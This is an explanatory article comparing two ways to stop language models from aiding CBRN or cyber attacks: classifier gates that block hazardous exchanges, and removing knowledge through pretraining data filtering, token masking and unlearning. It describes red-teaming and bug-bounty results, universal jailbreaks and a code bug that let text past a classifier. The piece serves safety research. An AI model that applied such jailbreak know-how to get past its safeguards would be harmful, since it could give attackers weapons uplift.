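# Blocking hazardous answers with classifiers or removing hazardous knowledge from the model

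## What is the difference between blocking an answer and removing the knowledge?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, a long first phase in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until the model predicts a very large corpus of text well. Some of that text contains dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. For example, the virology that helps a vaccine laboratory can also help someone who wants to make a weapon. Developers worry mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and about cyberattacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company Anthropic, which that year tightened the protections around its model Claude Opus 4 because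 it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use CBRN weapons.

A developer can prevent that help in two ways. It can leave the knowledge in the model and block dangerous exchanges with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hazardous and harmless. Or it can try to make a model that lacks the knowledge, by filtering the text before pretraining or by changing the weights afterwards. A casual user who asks a forbidden question may notice no difference, because neither approach gives a useful answer, but the difference appears when someone tries to get around the safeguard.

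### Where each safeguard acts

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, one that people can reach only through the developer's servers, how to rebuild a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. Choices the developer made months earlier partly determine whether the user gets a useful answer.

Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) from the corpus, so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, dropped documents containing terms typical of dual-use biology and then trained models from scratch on the rest. A model that never trained on the relevant virology has much less to draw on when a user asks about it.

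After pretraining, the developer can train the model further to deal with the virus question in two different ways. It can teach the model to refuse, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, described as the primary safeguard of the time. Or it can apply unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses, or stops showing, chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues did this by pushing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, towards those of a self-described novice on hazardous text and holding them steady on ordinary text. A related technique, the circuit breaker, trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous content.

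The remaining safeguards act only once the user has sent the question. A classifier gate is a separate model, or a small linear classifier on the main model's activations (a linear probe), that reads an exchange and blocks it if it looks hazardous. The gate can stop the request before the main model responds, or it can check the output. An exchange classifier judges the output together with the input, so it can flag laboratory instructions that look harmless on their own. These safeguards don't change the main model's weights, so any hazardous procedure the weights contained is still there.

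Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that engineers cannot delete knowledge from a model as they would delete an entry from a database, because nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information among the parameters. Developers can, with some confidence, delete documents from the training set and train a new model. This works on discrete pieces of data, such as one paper on designing novel viruses. It does not directly target a general ability, such as working out how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may assemble from many sources that each looked harmless. Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing information from the parameters gives no guarantee about outputs. For hazardous biology, deleting a few notorious papers would therefore achieve little, and a training-data filter has to take out something closer to a whole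 subject.

The term "unlearning" is even more ambiguous. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim to suppress it. Suppression methods can act on the input, the hidden activations or the output scores, and Bogen and colleagues even count output filters as suppression. Even when "unlearning" refers only to changing the trained model itself, it can mean either removing the knowledge or merely hiding it, so that an attacker can still recover it from the weights.

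### What a model knows and what it will say

A model trained to refuse a hazardous question about a virus may still know the whole answer. Attackers have long exploited this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning, which removes the knowledge itself, partly because a jailbroken model can reveal little of what it no longer knows.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared what models know with what they are willing to answer. They put each question from a public test of hazardous knowledge to two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in two forms. One form offered four answers and asked for a letter. The other gave no options, and the model replied in its own words, ten times per question for Llama and eight for Qwen. The models refused a substantial share of the open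 questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, including questions that Llama had declined in more than half of its open attempts. They chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on ones they had never refused.

Inside Llama, the team found that the probability of the correct letter jumped in the middle layers, whether or not the model would have refused the open-ended version of the question, while the probability of a refusal's opening word stayed near zero. When the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that most promoted the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The increase in refusal was small, and smaller still in Qwen, so the account of the mechanism is less secure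 than the behavioural finding that a refusal from these models was no sign that the knowledge was missing.

Filtering training data may also affect a model's knowledge and its willingness differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out text on hazardous biology produced models that durably lacked that knowledge, whereas other groups who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien's group suspects that models learn precise facts from a small subset of documents, so filtering out those documents keeps the model from learning the facts, while a propensity such as rudeness or compliance requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. This conjecture fits a handful of experiments on fairly small models. If it is right, filtering is much better suited to removing a weapon recipe than a general readiness to help with harm.

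### Three levels of access

How much this difference matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. The weakest attacker can only send prompts. They can rephrase a request, role-play or spread it over many conversations, but every message passes through the developer's servers, and so through any filters the developer has put there.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them more access than ordinary users have. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The customer can use the private version this produces but doesn't receive its weights. An attacker can submit examples meant to undo the model's refusals or restore a hazardous capability. The developer still runs the resulting model and can inspect the training examples, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,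 2026) lists detecting deliberately disguised training data as an unsolved problem for such services.

The strongest attacker has the model's weights, either because the developer published them (making the model open-weight) or because someone stole them. This attacker can fine-tune the model without supervision, edit its activations or delete components, and no one can take the copy back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

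A classifier that blocks hazardous answers is separate software, so anyone who obtains the model's weights can run the model without it. Removal is meant to keep working in that case because the knowledge is missing from the weights themselves. Every copy has the same gap, and an attacker must teach the missing knowledge back. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the defender can only hope to make that work laborious. Later sections cover the evidence on how much work it takes.

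The rest of this comparison depends on two questions. The first is which approach still works at each level of access. The second is whether one approach can replace the other, so that a developer with good classifiers could skip filtering, or a developer with a well-filtered model could skip classifiers.

### Uplift

Answering either question requires some measure of harm prevented, and the usual one is uplift: how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what other tools allow. For a given person and task it is a difference between two probabilities:

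uplift = P(success with the model and other tools) − P(success with other tools alone)

In an invented example, someone has a 2% chance of completing a task with a search engine and textbooks, and a 5% chance with a model as well, so the uplift is three percentage points. Uplift depends as much on the chance without the model as on the chance with it. A model that recites a textbook fact may provide almost no uplift, so a safeguard that blocks that answer may prevent almost no harm.

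Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. In misuse research, the comparison group usually has the internet but no model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports such a trial with people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those who could also use several language models did significantly better on nearly all tasks than those with only the internet, and some matched or exceeded experts.

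Those tasks were done on a computer, however. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", the gain in what a person can do at a bench, and treats laboratory skill as one of the main barriers to a novice making a biological weapon. Uplift also depends on who receives it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and put the same information into practice. States are already highly capable and may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

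Measuring this is laborious. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared access to one pre-release model with access to the internet. Recruiters invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams. Researchers can't repeat that for each variant of each safeguard, so most experiments on removal use a less laborious substitute.

### WMDP-Bio and its limits

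The usual stand-in for hazardous knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues published. Subject experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, which have four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. The topics include bioweapons history, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Li and colleagues' paper has 1,520 biology questions, while Epifantsev and colleagues used a version with 1,273, so scores in different studies may be based on different sets of questions.

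The questions are deliberately harmless. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics instead. For instance, research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses, so a model that lost the former should lose much of the latter. To check this, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that reviewers had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning, the models scored about the same on this private set as on the public one. That is decent support for using the public questions as a proxy, though the check covers only two models and one unlearning method, and the private questions share the format of the public ones.

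A high score on the multiple-choice test is weak evidence of danger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be able to recall the facts but not combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. The score also doesn't show whether the model would answer a user, because the standard procedure takes whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability and can't record a refusal.

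A multiple-choice score is imperfect evidence of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct on 42% of questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time. The same paper tested a small model, gemma-2b-it, with the options in every possible order. The model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders, and for 39 of those it did so even when the researchers left the question out.

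Test-taking tricks are a serious problem for removal experiments. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it passed 50% on the full benchmark, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer. A filtered model could therefore have looked knowledgeable through such tricks alone, so they built two stricter versions of the benchmark. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together.

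A low score is more informative, and Li and colleagues take it as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. But suppression can also produce a low score, so researchers testing removal try to recover the knowledge before concluding that it is gone. A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to provide limited uplift because a person who can find the passage with a search tool could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than outsiders do and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

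## How do classifiers block hazardous requests, and how well do they hold?

A classifier has to recognise a hazardous request in whatever form an attacker writes it. Anthropic has published the designs of two generations of such classifiers, along with results from thousands of hours of attempts to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which was designed to block universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get past safeguards on the great majority of questions in a hazardous field, effectively turning the model into one without safeguards. A trick that works on one question in ten gives a novice little, because a novice needs detailed help with many separate steps and can't check whether an answer is right.

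### Training a classifier from written rules

The developer first writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted and forbidden. The chemical-weapons version permits content on high-school chemistry and forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. The constitution lists permitted topics to keep the classifiers from blocking too much harmless chemistry.

A model without refusal training then writes questions that span the rules, with both harmful and harmless answers to each. The team translates and paraphrases this material and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. It also uses a model to generate more attacks and adds ordinary harmless exchanges. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates new training data.

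The team uses this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

This streaming lets users see text immediately, but the system can't undo a decision to stop. What matters in use is therefore the highest estimate so far, and Sharma and colleagues shift towards that quantity during training:

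p = (1 − ω) · σ(z at token t) + ω · (the highest σ(z) at any token up to t)

Here z is the classifier's raw score, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, which shifts training from the token-by-token score to the running maximum. Training starts with the token-by-token score because it is more stable, and ends with the running maximum because it matches how the classifier is used in deployment.

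### The first tests, in 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype classifier system through a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the system answer ten forbidden CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, and none gave full detail on more than five.

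One reported attack did seem to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Such a safeguard can therefore fail because of errors in the surrounding code even when the classifier is right.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. Participants could also earn their payout with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

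Sharma and colleagues then replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% rate is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. In this test, refusal training reduced the success rate much less than the classifiers did.

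The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. To connect this with uplift, Sharma and colleagues model a weapons process as a series of independent steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their model also allows for partial answers. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can retry, so the calculation mainly illustrates why scattered successes may help an attacker little.

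Anthropic next trained a lighter version that refused far fewer harmless requests. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

The company then opened a demonstration system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product, because an automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.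 Still, it did not repeat the prototype's clean record.

### The 2026 redesign

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the two-classifier design and found further weaknesses, which arose partly because the output classifier read each answer without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer against that prompt as the model writes it, a batch of tokens at a time.

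Reading everything twice with a fairly large classifier takes a lot of compute, so the team next built a two-stage cascade. A small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger, more accurate one. The first stage can have many false alarms because it only escalates exchanges, and the second stage decides whether to block them.

The last step was to replace the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. The main model computes activations at every layer for every token anyway, and the probe converts them into a probability at almost no extra cost:

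p(harmful, given tokens 1 to t) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

In this formula, ψₜ is the list of the main model's activations at token t, joined across all layers. W holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and b, and uses the sigmoid to turn the total into a probability. The weights are learned from one model's activations, so the developer has to train a separate probe for each model.

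The raw score, Wᵀψₜ + b, can jump from one token to the next. A single token with a freak activation could push it over the threshold, and one flag blocks the rest of the answer, so an isolated spike would cut off a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw score over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) · (sum of the raw scores at tokens t − 15 to t)

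The score stays high only if the text looks hazardous for several tokens in a row. In deployment the system uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, so an answer that becomes hazardous only in its final paragraph is labelled harmful from its first word. An ordinary training objective would therefore teach the probe to give harmless openings high scores. To avoid this, the team weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless then add little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

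Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into its training. Attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time, and it performed nearly as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to miss different attacks, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The team chose the weights for this average on the same test data, which biases the result in the combination's favor, although an equal mix did almost as well.

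In the final system, the probe screens every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts

Bug bounty participants tried to get each of the four designs to answer eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

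| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. By a standard Poisson calculation, two finds in 226,000 queries are compatible with a true rate from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand, which includes the old system's rate. Together, the three newer systems had eight finds in about 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand. That is less than half the old rate and better evidence of an improvement. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the classifiers guarded different versions of Claude and the team changed the questions and the bounty terms before testing the cascade.

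Participants found four jailbreaks against the old system that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No jailbreak against that system got answers to all eight questions at half detail.

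No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's result also comes from the bounty, so we don't know how that system would fare against the same experts.

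### Tests by outsiders

Government testers have had more success than the bounty hunters. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak that these testers developed against its safeguards, and says it did more in response than patch that one exploit.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its own experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in this effort between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Even so, the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

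The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these testers. OpenAI gave UK AISI's team unreleased prototypes of its biosecurity safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test the others separately.

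FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, tried a simpler approach in July 2026. It combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding each one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of finding one above $14,200.

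These figures apply to whole products, including refusal training and any other protections, so they can't isolate the effect of classifiers. FAR.AI also describes its standard as a minimum because it covers only known techniques. A more determined attacker can do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

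### What "robust" means

Developers do not claim that their classifiers are unbreakable, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Here, a robust classifier is one that takes a lot of time, skill and money to get past. A requirement of a hundred hours of expert work may stop a lone novice but barely delay a well-funded group. Getting past a classifier can also become much easier after the first success, because whoever finds a jailbreak can publish it.

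A model's robustness can also vary widely by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to the effort companies put into preventing a few kinds of misuse.

Jailbreaks that get past classifiers may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, under two jailbreaks that work against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The team was worried by the gap between the two because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

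A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. Amazon researchers had got past the model's cyber safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, which would mean the jailbreak gave almost no uplift.

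Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and argues that a minor jailbreak may get through the margin without reaching anything dangerous. After the dispute, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting the model back on sale.

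The industry has begun to grade jailbreaks along these lines. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft scores a cyber jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score limits the rest, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a low rating even if it is easy to find.

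Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the top level on the company's own scale. How much weight that finding deserves depends on who has looked for such jailbreaks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, before its release. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but ITPro cites reports that the White House asked both companies to hold back their next models until US authorities had tested them.

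## How is hazardous knowledge kept out of a model during pretraining?

A developer who filters pretraining data must decide which of several hundred million documents to train the model on. Experts can't read that many, so the filter has to be automatic and use little compute. O'Brien and colleagues ran a crude test on every document and a more careful one only on the documents the first test flagged.

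### Filtering whole documents

The team started from 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had gathered as examples of the biology behind WMDP-Bio, along with 66,360 papers on general biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then kept only those that pointed to biological risk by themselves. The team also dropped terms that had less than 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. A published sample includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also general words such as "bioinformatics".

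A program then searched each training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the web text passed with no further check. The developer can discard the rest or send it to a classifier.

O'Brien's group built that classifier from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, unlike most of the web, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and added web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier rejected a document if any passage scored above about 1%. With a 50% threshold, the same two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

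Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text. The last 50 billion formed an annealing phase, with a higher share of scientific papers and worked instructions. The team's two main filters both discarded every web document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the total. In the annealing phase, the strong filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36% of documents. The weak filter sent flagged documents to the classifier and removed 4.96% of documents. The team repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

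The team then tested what the models knew when an attacker could only prompt them. It used its two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, the harder-to-guess multiple-choice set and the cloze set, which scores each answer separately.

| Model | Multiple choice (chance 25%) | Cloze (chance 25%) | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
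| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions but still scored nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. Test-taking tricks probably explain some of that margin, but some may be leftover knowledge. The team also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because filtering had removed practice with the multiple-choice format. It trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, and both gained about two points, which ruled out that explanation.

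Filtering barely changed scores on the general benchmarks, which cover academic subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. The filtered models were also fairly resistant to prompts containing sixteen worked examples or an automatically optimised string of text, although circuit breakers did better against the worked examples.

These were weak models to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions and 46.3% on the cloze questions. The filters therefore had a modest amount of knowledge to remove, and the experiment can't show how much of it a more capable model would keep.

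The filters also discarded a lot of harmless text. In labelled tests, only 44% to 58% of the documents the blocklist flagged were hazardous. Even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. It also removed abstracts on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, whose absence a medical user might well notice. Four benchmarks can't show every such gap, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways standard tests don't detect.

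The team also used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then added these versions to the training data for the annealing phase. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. The team suspects that biology-related text, even when false, helped the models exploit clues in the test.

### Filtering single tokens

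Removing whole documents from the training data also removes their harmless text, and it can miss short hazardous passages in documents that look harmless overall. Models can learn from such passages. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

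They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. This is a demanding test because the two subjects are closely related, and an imprecise filter would damage the model's knowledge of both.

No large corpus had every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford generated the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had one language model describe each feature in words, and had another pick out the medical descriptions, which gave them 600 features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average.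 The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features at all, and this repeated until no new tokens were labelled. The spreading is meant to label all three words in "insert the catheter", for example, although only the last is medical by itself.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the pair labelled a sample and used it to train a linear probe on a much smaller model they had built for the purpose. The smaller model reads text in both directions because a token such as "virus" may concern medicine or computer security, and the words after it can show which.

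Token filtering adds a switch, mₜ, to each token's term in the prediction error that pretraining reduces:

loss = sum over all tokens t of mₜ · (−log p(token t, given the earlier tokens))

Each token's loss is multiplied by 0 if the token is medical and by 1 otherwise, so the model isn't trained to predict medical text. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the input as context for later words. This keeps sentences coherent, but the model may learn something about the medical terms from the surrounding text. Removal is stricter because it also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

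To compare this with dropping documents, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered anything between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to biology. The advantage over whole-document filtering held at every model size they tried, and it grew. They measured it as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

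For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Under the usual rule for efficient training, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters with document filtering, and about 20 million with token removal.

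The same models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were not noticeably worse at science and the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Another model graded their free-form answers to consumer health questions and marked far fewer correct than the unfiltered model's. The paper reports a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

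A model trained without data on a subject might also fail to recognise it, which would make it hard to train the model to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They suspect that the token-filtered model had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction is enough to refuse a whole field, but filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble applying different rules to each.

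### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Both kinds of filtering depend on finding the hazardous text, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, a method meant to tolerate some missed text. The model trains on hazardous text, but the method confines what it learns from that text to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards.

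The developer first reserves part of every layer for hazardous knowledge. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the layer's other main component. The training data falls into three groups, and each gets different treatment:

| Training data | What the method does |
|---|---|
| Confidently labelled hazardous | Computes the gradients (the directions in which each weight should change), then sets them to zero for all weights outside the reserved part |
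| Confidently labelled harmless | Switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to do without them |
| Everything else | Trains all the weights as usual |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. A hazardous document that nobody labelled falls in the last group, so it could change any of the model's weights. In practice, it seems to change mostly the reserved weights, because once the labelled examples have established hazardous knowledge there, similar text activates those weights.

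Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for hazardous knowledge. They measured leakage, the share of the overlooked Spanish that effectively reached the rest of the model. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Under a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

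The explanation for this result is incomplete. Overlooked Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as the explanation predicts, but it changed the other weights by about the same amount as English text. The team suggests that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, and leaves that for later work.

A second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model of 254 million parameters, with biology as the subject to remove. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained natural errors. The team compared the method with a narrow filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a broad one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% on a subject means that an unfiltered model could have done equally well on it with 38% less training compute.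 The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects.

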